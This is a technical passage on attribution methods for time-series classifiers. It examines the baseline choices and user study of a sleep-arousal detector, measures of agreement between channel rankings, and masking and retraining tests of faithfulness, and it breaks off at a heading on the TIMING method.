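Kraft and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one as a baseline. They accept that it may cause artefacts in some channels because they were not looking for new physiological signs of arousal, and an unfaithful explanation would let them see whether scorers noticed it.

The preprocessing suggests that artefacts might arise in the derived channels. The researchers normalise each raw channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the noise baseline at least matches its average and spread. They scale the derived channels to a range from 0 to 1. About half of the noise values are below 0 and about 16% are above 1, so roughly two thirds of the baseline values are outside the derived channels' range.

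This difference affects comparisons between channels. The single EEG lead is a raw channel, but the four summaries of EEG frequency are derived. DeepLIFT compares the lead with noise of a similar size and the summaries with noise mostly outside their range. Matching the noise to each channel's mean and spread would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of noise.

Noise also changes much faster than a slow signal. The pulse sensor, for example, records four values a second, which preprocessing upsamples to 256. The baseline has a new random value at each of these 256 points, so the difference $x - x'$ can change sign many times while the pulse reading barely changes. A rule that keeps only positive attributions then discards the negative ones that would have offset them. The threshold removes the smallest remaining values, but larger ones still count towards the channel's score.

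### Twenty channels for the dataset

For the global explanation, Kraft and colleagues sum each channel's attributions over all time points and events. A bar chart shows the 20 highest channel totals as percentages. Abdominal breathing comes first, followed by pulse and chest breathing. The chart uses the medium threshold, so its percentages describe relatively large positive attributions, not shares of the detector's score.

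According to the study's methods section, the event pool contains all events from the test patients selected for the user study, but the scorers were told that the chart covered all arousal events in the dataset. These pools could differ greatly, because the dataset has 113 recordings and the scorers worked with only four after their training session. Most of the other recordings were also used to train the detector.

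The four recordings are not typical either. The researchers chose them because the detector performed well and fairly consistently on them. On these four nights, 431 of its 1,239 detections (35%) were false alarms, meaning they did not match a labelled arousal, compared with 43% across all 14 test recordings. If the chart pools every detection from the four nights, it mixes explanations of correct detections with those of many false alarms, but still contains a smaller share of false alarms than a typical sample would.

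The researchers neither scale the events nor average within each patient first, so the four patients do not count equally. One recording supplied 391 detections and another 254.

#### Breathing and pulse ahead of the EEG

Breathing and pulse can be among the leading channels even though scorers must see an arousal in the EEG before they can count it. Training rewards the network for predicting the scorers' labels from any channel, so breathing and pulse are useful if they help predict what a scorer would see in the EEG.

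They aren't necessarily the most informative channels on their own. When Kraft and colleagues trained detectors on one channel at a time, the EEG lead gave the best F2 score, 0.60. Abdominal breathing reached 0.53, pulse 0.48 and chest breathing 0.46. A network that receives all the channels can get the same information from several of them, so a channel's attribution in that network may differ from how useful it is alone.

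The EEG's contribution may also be spread over the raw lead, the four frequency summaries and the sleep stages. Each could rank below abdominal breathing even if together they contributed more. The same problem affects breathing, which the detector receives as chest movement, abdominal movement, their sum, two airflow signals and several derived measures. Comparing EEG with breathing would require a score for each group of channels.

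One scorer commented that the detector's data differed greatly from what a human scorer normally looks at. Another suggested that the detector should prioritize increases in EEG frequency and consider other signals afterwards. Kraft and colleagues propose always showing an EEG channel in the local explanation. This would help scorers apply the rules, but the display should then distinguish an EEG channel added for the scorer from channels chosen by rank.

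### A different ranking for one event

An appendix to the study compares DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP on one randomly selected arousal. Both methods rank the same three channels highest, but only one of these, abdominal breathing, is also in the top three of the dataset chart.

| | Dataset chart | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Leading channels | Abdominal breathing, pulse, chest breathing | Chin muscle (EMG), abdominal breathing, left eye |
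| Events | All events from the selected patients, or from the dataset | One arousal |
| Attribution threshold | Medium | Low |
| Method | DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP |

Pulse changes rank most clearly. It is second in the dataset chart, but Kraft and colleagues count it among the less important channels for the single arousal. Both rankings could be correct, because pulse may contribute strongly to many arousals but little to this one.

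The thresholds may also contribute, because lowering the threshold adds smaller attributions and so favours channels that have many of them. To separate the two effects, an analyst could rank the channels for this arousal again at the medium threshold. Counting how often each channel ranks in the top three across all events would then show whether the arousal is unusual.

Every channel in the top three of either ranking is a raw signal. The raw signals may matter most to the network, but the result could also arise because the baseline treats raw and derived channels differently. Both rankings use this baseline, so their agreement on abdominal breathing does not rule out an artefact of the baseline.

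#### DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP

Kraft and colleagues first compare the two methods over time within each channel. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put their values in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was weak for most channels. Only abdominal breathing had a moderate correlation. Chin muscle and the left eye were slightly lower, and pulse was the lowest.

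They then sum each channel's positive attributions over time and compare how the two methods order the channels, which gives a correlation of 0.93. The two results are compatible because summing discards the timing. Suppose DeepLIFT gives a channel the attributions (0, 8, 1, 0) and GradientSHAP gives it (1, 0, 8, 0). The rank correlation over time is about −0.06, but both sets of attributions sum to 9.

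A weak correlation over time can also overstate the disagreement a user would see. Rank correlation gives the order of tiny attributions as much influence as the order of the peaks, so if most values in a channel are close to zero, small random errors can determine much of the result. The researchers saw similarities around the peaks of the leading channels even though the correlations for those channels were at best moderate.

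Part of the disagreement over time may also come from GradientSHAP's sampling noise, especially if Kraft and colleagues kept Captum's default of five samples. Running GradientSHAP twice on the same arousal would show how much its attributions vary between runs.

The correlation of 0.93 does not establish that GradientSHAP would reproduce the dataset chart, because it appears to have been computed from the one arousal. Kraft and colleagues call it a comparison of global relevance, but they describe summing over time and not over events. They say that they would need more events to find out whether the poor agreement on pulse is an exception.

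Even for this arousal, with a rank correlation of 0.93, the two methods could display different channels. With about 40 channels, that correlation corresponds to a typical difference of four or five places between the rankings. A channel that DeepLIFT ranks eighth could rank twelfth with GradientSHAP and disappear from the ten channels on the screen. Snoring sound was one of the few channels whose rank differed substantially.

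### Eight scorers with and without explanations

The user study tested opaque assistance, in which scorers saw only the detector's suggestions, and transparent assistance, in which they also saw explanations. Kraft and colleagues provided each kind either from the start or as quality control, in which scorers first marked the arousals unaided and then revised their work.

Each scorer worked under all four conditions, in random order, on about three hours of sleep per condition. All eight had at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight. They then divided it by the detector's own F1 score on the same recording:

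$$\text{relative F1} = \frac{F1_{\text{scorer with detector}}}{F1_{\text{detector alone}}}$$

A relative F1 of 1 means that the scorer's final marks matched the dataset's labels as well as the detector's did.

| Assistance | Scorer with detector, F1 | Detector alone, F1 | Relative F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |
| Quality control, opaque | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
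| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| From the start, opaque | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |

In quality control, relative F1 was about 30% higher with transparent assistance (95% confidence interval 20% to 40%). With assistance from the start, the difference was 8% and not statistically significant. Scorers took roughly twice as long with transparent assistance in both cases, partly because the study required them to engage with the explanations. Some scorers worked about equally fast with both kinds of assistance, so practice might reduce the extra time.

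The 30% gain in relative F1 needs careful interpretation because each condition used a different recording. The scorers' own F1 was only about 13% higher with transparent quality control. The rest of the gain comes from dividing by a lower detector score, 0.66 instead of 0.75. When scorers had assistance from the start, their own F1 was lower in the transparent condition, and their relative F1 was higher only because of this division.

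Dividing by the detector's score is meant to make recordings of different difficulty comparable, but this works only if recordings that are harder for the detector are proportionally harder for scorers. Within each condition, all eight scorers had the same recording, so adding scorers would not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recording. Swapping the recordings between conditions for half of the scorers would have separated them.

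Comparing scorers with their own unaided work on the same recording avoids part of this problem. Kraft and colleagues report such a comparison for the total number of arousals, using an accuracy score that equals 1 when the total is exactly right. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with transparent quality control and from 0.73 to 0.78 with opaque quality control. Neither increase was statistically significant.

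#### Which display helped

The scorers liked the transparent version. They rated its usefulness at 9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the opaque version, and their trust in it at 8.8, compared with 7.3. But the transparent version added several displays at once, which they also rated separately:

| Display | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Curve of the detector's score over time | 8.5 |
| Local explanation | 8.4 |
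| Global explanation | 7.1 |
| Marker at the predicted onset | 6.9 |
| Score of the suggested event | 6.5 |

The score curve also showed the detection threshold. Scorers had all these displays together, so the gain in relative F1 cannot be credited to the attributions alone. The score curve could plausibly explain the gain instead, since it was rated as highly as the local explanation and shows directly how doubtful a suggestion is. One scorer missed having the score and threshold when working with the opaque version.

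The local explanation may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the attribution values. One scorer valued it for showing extra channels that did not fit on the main screen. Another trial could compare the score curve alone, the curve with the signals and their DeepLIFT attributions, and the curve with the same signals but randomly placed dots. If the last two worked equally well, the benefit would come from seeing the signals.

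The global chart's lower rating makes sense for this task, because a scorer deciding whether to accept a suggestion needs evidence about that event, and the chart is the same for every event. The chart is more useful for learning how the detector generally works. Six of the eight scorers could name patterns that triggered detections, including changes in pulse, breathing and leg movements, but they had seen both kinds of explanation, so it is unclear which one they learned this from.

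All eight found the explanations completely understandable and said the explanations helped them check suggestions. They rated plausibility at 8.5. These answers do not show that the attributions were faithful to the network, because a scorer can judge whether a highlighted signal looks relevant to an arousal but cannot see whether the network used it.

### Accuracy against an expert consensus

All the F1 scores above use the dataset's labels, which were also used to train the detector. One expert labelled each recording, so the labels reflect individual habits. Kraft and colleagues therefore combined the original labels with the eight scorers' unaided marks to build a second standard for the two quality-control recordings.

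They grouped marks that were close in time and kept groups with marks from at least two people. An algorithm then alternated between estimating how likely each group was to be a real arousal and how reliable each person was. Marks from people who agreed more with the likely arousals got more weight in the next estimate. The final consensus contained 76 arousals.

| Average F1 | Dataset labels | Expert consensus |
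|---|---|---|
| Unaided scorers | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers with the detector | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Detector alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The detector helped the scorers match the dataset's labels significantly better, but it did not measurably improve their match with the consensus. Recall rose from 0.69 to 0.84, but precision fell from 0.51 to 0.44. The detector had therefore moved the scorers towards the labelling style it was trained on, without making them agree better with their colleagues.

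The consensus is also biased toward the scorers' unaided work, because it includes their own unaided marks. The experts agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.11. The researchers also combined transparent and opaque quality control in this comparison, so it does not show whether the explanations made a difference when measured against the consensus.

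The detector's low threshold explains part of the result. It found 73 of the 76 consensus arousals but added 137 false alarms. Raising the threshold from 0.11 to 0.29 would have increased its F1 from 0.51 to 0.59, although the researchers chose 0.29 by looking at the test data. AJMC's *Deep Learning Model Matches Expert Agreement in Sleep Arousal Scoring* reports that a newer detector has done better, with a median agreement with ten independent scorers that was higher than their agreement with one another.

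A detector with many false alarms can help scorers only if they reject the false alarms. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), an experiment on classifying sleep stages, correct recommendations raised scorers' accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it. In the arousal study, one scorer accepted so many suggestions that the final marks missed only one consensus arousal but included 236 false alarms. The same scorer judged that the detector had marked 95% of arousals correctly.

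During quality control, scorers added many events and deleted few. With transparent assistance they added more, and half of them still deleted none of their own marks. The local explanation may have encouraged this, because it shows only evidence for an arousal. Also showing negative attributions would give scorers a reason to doubt a suggestion, and a trial could test whether they then accept fewer false alarms.

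## Whether methods and repeated runs agree on the ranking

DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ranked the channels for one sleep arousal almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but agreed only weakly on when each channel mattered. Agreement between methods therefore depends on whether the analyst compares channel rankings or timing. Even with a single method, the ranking can change if the analyst draws new random samples, adds patients or retrains the network.

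### Measures of agreement

Spearman's correlation compares the positions of each channel in two rankings. If $d_c$ is the difference between the two positions of channel $c$, and there are $n$ channels without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is instead based on pairs of channels. It is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs.

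Both measures give a swap at the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the same swap at the top. Suppose two rankings of 40 channels are identical except that the channels in places 1 to 5 trade places with those in 6 to 10. Each of these ten channels moves five places, which lowers Spearman's correlation only to 0.98, but the two top fives have no channel in common.

The overlap between two rankings' top $k$ channels shows how far they agree on the most important channels. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of channels in both top-$k$ sets divided by the number in at least one. Two top-five sets that share three channels score 3/7, or 0.43. The index is informative only when $k$ is small compared with the number of channels. Two top-15 sets from 19 channels must share at least 11, so their index is at least 11/19, or about 0.58.

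Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, found this gap between the measures in real data. They trained six models to predict from 47 inputs whether a shipment travels by air, and ranked the inputs with SHAP. Spearman's correlation between the models' rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, largely because the models agreed that most inputs barely matter. The Jaccard index of the models' top five inputs averaged only 0.44, and one pair of models had just one top-five input in common.

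Which model looked most stable also depended on the measure. Over 20 training runs, logistic regression had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two models built from decision trees, but the tree models had the most stable top-five lists.

### Same totals, different timing

Comparing whole attribution maps is stricter than comparing channel rankings, because the maps must agree on time points as well as channels. An analyst can correlate the entries of two maps or measure how much their highest entries overlap.

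Two methods can be certain to agree on channel totals and still disagree on timing. Suppose the output is a sum of functions $f_c$ that each read one channel. With the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give channel $c$ the signed total

$$\sum_t A[c,t] = f_c(x_c) - f_c(x'_c)$$

because completeness holds for each function separately. It doesn't determine how a method divides the total over time. If $f_c$ is the minimum of two positive values and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller value, while Shapley values split it evenly. The channel's total is the same either way. The guarantee no longer holds if the network combines channels or if the analyst sums only positive or absolute attributions.

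Small shifts in time can also make maps look more different than they are. If two methods place a brief burst of attribution a tenth of a second apart, their highest entries may not overlap at all. Summing the signed attributions in one-second bins before comparing the maps shows whether they differ only by such small shifts.

### Five methods on EEG recordings of depression

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* tests agreement using networks that distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people. The networks use InceptionTime, a convolutional design that applies filters of several lengths in parallel. Each input is a two-second window with 19 channels and 400 values per channel. The researchers trained five networks and tested each on a different fifth of the people, called a fold. On average, the networks classified 91% of people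 correctly.

The researchers scored each channel by averaging its absolute attributions over the time points of each window, combining each person's windows and then averaging the results over the folds. The 19 channels form 171 pairs, so Kendall's $\tau$ can be converted into the number of pairs that two methods order differently.

| Methods | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
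| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | about 6 |
| Integrated gradients and permutation | 0.89 | about 9 |
| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 | about 11 |
| DeepSHAP and each other method | 0.36 to 0.44 | about 48 to 55 |

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients agree most closely, partly because their calculations overlap. Grad-CAM weights the activity of a late network layer by its gradients, which locates evidence in time but not by channel, so the researchers supplemented it with the input multiplied by the gradient. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does nearly the same calculation, multiplying the input by an average gradient. The agreement between integrated gradients and permutation is stronger evidence for the ranking because permutation uses no gradients. It measures how much the probability falls when a channel's signal is swapped with that of other windows.

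DeepSHAP's disagreement is harder to interpret because its set-up was different. Its baseline was a set of 40 random training windows, while integrated gradients used zeros or noise. The researchers also applied integrated gradients only to true positives, and they do not report doing the same for DeepSHAP. Running both methods with the same baseline and windows would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves.

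The profiles varied considerably between folds, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) between 0.55 and 0.58 for every method. Some of this variation may have raised or lowered all channels together, which would not change their order. Each fold had its own network and its own test subjects, so the coefficient does not separate the effect of the network from that of the subjects.

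Channel scores were also fairly even, with Gini coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 (all channels score the same) to nearly 1 (one channel dominates). Small changes could therefore reorder many channels. Combining the five methods put T6, O2 and F4 first, all on the right side of the head. The researchers found no consistent timing patterns across folds or people, so they mainly report channel totals.

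### Hip channels first or last

An earlier study, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), found a sharper disagreement using recordings of the military press, an exercise in which people lift a weight overhead. Eight channels track, from video, the heights of both shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. The classifiers distinguish correct form from three kinds of error.

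| Channel | Accuracy alone | Rank by accuracy | Rank by SHAP | Rank by dCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left elbow | 0.60 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Right elbow | 0.59 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Right wrist | 0.58 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Left wrist | 0.57 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Left shoulder | 0.52 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Right shoulder | 0.49 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Left hip | 0.39 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Right hip | 0.36 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Spearman's correlation between the SHAP and dCAM rankings is about −0.2, but the hips account for nearly all of the disagreement. Across the other six channels, the correlation is 0.89.

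On jump recordings with three channels, SHAP and dCAM gave the same ranking, although two random rankings of three channels would match one time in six. The methods did not always agree on timing. For one jump, both highlighted the same channel, but SHAP marked a small peak and dCAM marked the start of the next, higher peak.

#### How dCAM works

*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) starts from class activation mapping, which works on networks that average their last convolutional layer over time before classifying. Undoing that average shows how much each time point contributes to a class, but it doesn't give separate scores for each channel because the first layer has already mixed the channels.

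To recover the channels, dCAM uses a network trained on inputs that contain the channels in several orders. It then follows these steps:

1. It shuffles the channels many times and computes an activation map for each order.
2. For each channel $c$, position $p$ and time $t$, it averages the activation over the cases where $c$ was in position $p$. This gives $M[c,p,t]$.
3. It multiplies the variance of these averages over positions by the overall activation at that time, $\mu(t)$:

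$$\text{dCAM}[c,t] = \mathrm{Var}_p\big(M[c,p,t]\big)\,\mu(t)$$

The idea is that moving a channel changes the activation if the channel is important, but not if it is irrelevant. The scores do not satisfy completeness, and the method can explain an existing detector only if the detector's network has this special design.

The activation can also be sensitive to a channel's position without the model using the channel's information. The hips are lower in the picture than the wrists, so moving a hip channel could change the activation simply because its values are at a different level. Nobody has tested whether this explains the hips' high rank.

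Serramazza and colleagues sampled 200 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight channels. In the tests of *dCAM*, recordings with more channels needed more samples. When the network correctly classified only a small share of the inputs with shuffled channels, the explanation was usually poor. That share is therefore a useful warning sign, although a high value did not guarantee a good explanation.

#### What single-channel accuracy can show

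Serramazza and colleagues used the accuracy of classifiers trained on single channels as a reference. This accuracy shows how much information a channel holds by itself for that type of classifier. The hip channels hold little, so a method that ranks them first should be checked.

As with the sleep-arousal detector, a channel's usefulness on its own can differ from its role in a network that uses all the channels. The best single channel reached 0.60, while the two classifiers explained with SHAP and dCAM reached 0.83 and 0.79 by combining channels. Recognising an asymmetrical lift, for instance, requires comparing left and right, so a channel that is weak alone could still be useful.

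The reference also favoured SHAP because its single-channel classifiers were ROCKET models, like the classifier that SHAP explained. ROCKET feeds the outputs of random filters to a linear classifier. dCAM explained a neural network, dResNet. The rankings could therefore differ because the classifiers used different channels.

#### What later work found

In *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) removed this confusion by applying several methods to the same dResNet. In a masking test on the eight military press channels, dCAM scored 0.358, barely above a random map (0.349), while SHAP scored 0.400 and ablation 0.455. These scores are for whole maps, so they don't directly test the hip ranking, but they make it less credible.

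dCAM did much better on artificial data where the researchers knew which values were informative. Its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect map, was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for ablation and 0.13 for SHAP. When the researchers grouped time points into segments, SHAP rose to 0.58. Neither method is therefore better on all data, and the treatment of time points matters as much as the choice between them.

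### Four sources of variation

An analyst can separate the causes of disagreement by changing one thing at a time.

| Source | Change | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | The method | Model, events, baseline and summing rule |
| Random sampling | The random seed of the explanation | Everything else |
| Events | The patients in the event pool | Model and method |
| Trained model | The random seed of the training | Training data, method and events |

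Random sampling affects the ranking most when it is based on a single event. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes repeated runs of Kernel SHAP in which the attributions changed only slightly but the ranks still changed. On two datasets, the top-ranked input stayed first in 96% to 97% of cases. On a third, it stayed first in 70% of cases with randomly chosen reference examples and in 80% with better-chosen ones. Averaging signed scores over many events reduces this noise.

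**The number of events** may matter less. *φ-Table* (2025) compares SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 examples with a ranking from up to 600, and reports that even the small samples gave stable rankings. Fifty arousals from two patients, however, would be weaker evidence than 50 examples from different people.

**The trained model** can strongly affect the ranking when channels are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP rankings from 50 models of the same breast cancer data reversed the order of highly correlated inputs in 28% to 48% of cases, where 50% would mean the order was random. Chest and abdominal breathing, which both ranked in the top three for the sleep-arousal detector, may be correlated enough to have the same problem.

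Retraining tends to change some parts of a ranking more than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports that rankings from 100 models agreed well on several of the most and least important inputs but not on those in the middle. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between folds of 0.84 to 0.94 for all inputs, but only 0.57 to 0.66 within a small group of related inputs. Scoring that group as a whole would avoid having to rank its members.

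### Intervals and ties

How much it matters to resample patients instead of single events depends on how alike each patient's events are. If each patient supplies $m$ events and the scores of two events from one patient have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ events are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 20 patients, 50 arousals each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 arousals are worth about 93. Resampling single arousals would make the intervals far too narrow.

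To bootstrap by patient, an analyst draws patients with replacement and keeps all of each patient's events together, counting them twice if the patient is drawn twice. After about 1,000 resampled pools, the middle 95% of each channel's scores and ranks gives its intervals. This requires no new attributions, but it requires enough patients. The four recordings in the sleep-arousal study allow only 35 different pools. The network also stays fixed, so the intervals leave out the variation from retraining.

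#### Comparing two channels

Whether one channel reliably outranks another depends on the gap between their average scores and on how much each score varies. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves a simple bound. If the scores of channels $i$ and $j$ are independent, with means $\mu_i > \mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$, channel $i$ ranks above channel $j$ with a probability of at least

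$$1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}$$

For means of 0.30 and 0.20 and standard deviations of 0.02, this is 92%.

However, scores from the same run are seldom independent. Suppose four retrained networks give breathing scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and pulse scores of 8, 18, 28 and 38. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but breathing scores 2 points higher in every run. If two channels are redundant and each run splits the attribution between them differently, one score falls as the other rises, and the gap varies more than it would if the scores were independent.

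The safer approach is to compute the difference between two channels' attribution scores within each run or resampled pool. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives the same advice for another kind of uncertainty, because the extremes of two separate intervals may occur under different conditions. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the data do not determine which channel ranks higher, and the analyst can report the two as tied.

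Ties do not always divide the channels into separate groups. For example, breathing may be tied with pulse, and pulse with EEG, while breathing is clearly ahead of EEG. Giving each channel a range of ranks, such as 1 to 2 for breathing and 1 to 3 for pulse, shows this better than a single order.

Checking many channels at once requires wider intervals. If 19 channels have separate 95% intervals with independent errors, all 19 intervals are correct only 38% of the time. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) constructs a rank interval for each feature so that, with a chosen probability, every interval contains that feature's true rank. The intervals stay valid when the analyst picks out the top channels afterwards, but they can be wide.

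### Agreement without correctness

Methods that use the same baseline can share errors caused by that baseline. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* includes a test with 20 informative channels. With a zero baseline, ablation selected only four of them and a Shapley method selected only two. With an average of class prototypes as the baseline, ablation selected 19 and the Shapley method selected nine.

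Two methods can also agree closely because they work in similar ways. SHAP and ablation, for example, both replace parts of the input and measure the change in the output. In the 2024 military press study, they selected the same eight of 50 channels for a transformer network, but only three of those eight were among the channels that experts had chosen. The experts' list does not prove which channels the network used either, since a network can rely on movements that a coach would ignore.

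Rankings can disagree without being wrong. In the freight study, Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest for each model. This changed the predicted probabilities by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for random inputs. Replacing the top-ranked inputs had the larger effect in all six models, so the rankings differed at least partly because the models relied on different inputs.

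## Testing a ranking by masking or removing channels

Attribution methods that agree on a ranking can share a fault, so the ranking also needs a direct test. To test what an existing model relies on, the analyst can use a masking test, which replaces channels in the input of the fixed model and measures the change in its output or accuracy. A retraining test removes the channels, trains a model again and compares its accuracy to test what information the data hold.

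### Reliance and information

Suppose the chest and abdominal breathing belts carry the same information about arousals, and a trained detector happens to use only the chest belt.

| Channels taken away | Masking test | Retraining test |
|---|---|---|
| Chest belt | Accuracy falls | No change, because the new detector uses the abdominal belt |
| Abdominal belt | No change | No change |
| Both belts | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

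A correct ranking for this detector puts the chest belt far above the abdominal belt. The masking test supports that order, but the retraining test does not distinguish the belts.

A ranking passes a masking test if masking its top channels changes the model's output much more than masking the same number of random channels. This is evidence that the model relies on those channels, at least for the events tested and the replacement values used. A ranking passes a retraining test if a new model trained only on its top channels is about as accurate as one trained on all channels. This shows that the top channels hold enough information for that kind of model, but the original model may have used others.

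The sleep-arousal detector trained without EEG, eye or chin-muscle channels is an example of retraining, so its result doesn't show how much the full detector relies on the EEG.

Researchers call the results of both tests "faithfulness." *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses a retraining test, reporting the accuracy of a separate model retrained on the 20% of time steps with the highest attributions. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) uses a masking test, setting the top 15% of inputs to zero. This lowered the AUROC by 64% on its epilepsy data. The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

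Since the AUROC cannot exceed 1, a fall of 64% leaves it below 0.37, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Lost information alone would lower it only to 0.5, so either the zeros acted as evidence for the wrong class, or masking the evidence for each prediction left mostly evidence against it.

### Inputs that no sensor would record

Masking can produce recordings unlike any in the training data, and the model's response to them may say little about how it handles real ones. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows this with two forecasting models that give identical outputs on all real data. The same construction works for channels. Suppose two belts always give the same reading, so $a = b$, and consider two models:

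$$f_1 = b \qquad\qquad f_2 = b + 5(b - a)$$

On every real recording the bracketed term is zero, so the models agree. If both readings are 1 and the analyst sets $a$ to zero, $f_1$ stays at 1 but $f_2$ rises to 6. In the forecasting version, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients also gave the redundant input an attribution of zero in one model and 0.20 in the other.

The preprint counts the 0.20 as an error, on the principle that models with identical outputs on real data should receive identical attributions. Whether that is right depends on what the attributions are used for. A hospital that wants to know what happens when a belt comes loose should care about the jump to 6, because a loose belt produces this kind of input.

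Realistic replacement values avoid the jump. FIT, for example, draws them from a generator that has learned which values are likely given the others. But with two identical belts, the generator would restore the missing reading exactly. Masking either belt alone would change nothing, so both would score zero even if breathing determined the whole output. The analyst would have to mask both belts together to see the effect.

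*GRAIL* (2026) scores each attribution method with two kinds of replacement, a neutral, unrealistic one and a realistic one, because neither is right for every purpose.

#### Three kinds of noise, three winners

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods*, found that the replacement values used in masking can determine which attribution method scores best. They examined InterpretTime, a masking test that replaces values with random noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On artificial two-class data, this noise pushed all four of their classifiers towards predicting the same class for every example. Accuracy fell to 50% whichever values they masked first, so the test could hardly separate good attributions from random ones. With the ResNet classifier, ablation scored 0.376 and a random map scored 0.371. When they used zeros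 and averages as replacement values instead, ablation scored 0.607 and the random map 0.321.

On the eight military press channels, three kinds of noise produced three different winners for the same transformer network. Higher scores are better.

| Replacement values | SHAP | Ablation | Permutation | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.871 | 0.776 | 0.653 | 0.522 |
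| Noise matched to each channel and time point | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.654 | 0.289 |
| Noise matched to the whole dataset | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.633 | 0.565 |

InterpretTime adds noise to the training data so that masked inputs look familiar to the model. This requires training a new model, so it can't be used to test a detector already in use. Serramazza and colleagues instead average the results over up to six kinds of replacement, after discarding any kind for which the attributions fail to beat a random map by at least 15%. This filter removes uninformative tests, but it is partly circular, because it also removes tests that correctly showed the attributions to be poor.

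### Effects that cancel

Masking tests often replace all the top-ranked values at once. Jang and colleagues argue that this favours methods whose top attributions share a sign. Suppose a detector adds up the effects of four channels: pulse +0.30, EEG −0.28, breathing +0.05 and snoring +0.04. A ranking by absolute size puts pulse and EEG first, but masking both changes the detector's score by only 0.02 because their effects nearly cancel. Masking breathing and snoring changes it by 0.09, so a poor ranking that puts those two first does better on the test.

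Their remedy is to mask values one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and add up the sizes of the changes. If $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the input after masking the $k$ highest-ranked values, and $F$ gives the probabilities of all classes, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \right\rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over the classes. For a detector with a single score, each term is the absolute change in that score. In the example, the good ranking now gets 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58 and the poor one 0.09. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, starts with the lowest-ranked values, so it should be small for a good ranking.

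Jang and colleagues compared CPD with the usual test on predictions of death in intensive care.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% of values (lower is better) | CPD for 50 values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed value | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute value | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

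In the first two rows, ranking the same attributions by signed value gives the best result in the usual test, but ranking them by absolute value gives a higher CPD. The choice of test should match how the analyst scored the channels. A signed or positive-only ranking is meant to show which channels raised the score, so masking its top channels together is a fair test. A ranking by absolute value needs the cumulative version.

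Jang and colleagues also object to measuring the drop in accuracy, because accuracy depends on the true labels. If a model has learned a misleading pattern, masking the inputs it relies on can make it more accurate, so a correct attribution map would fail the test. Measuring the change in the model's output avoids this problem.

CPD has its own weakness because it adds up every change in the score. A score that swings up and down as values are removed produces a high CPD even if it ends where it began. Jang and colleagues warn that ordering values so that positive and negative ones alternate can inflate the result.

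#### The TIMING method

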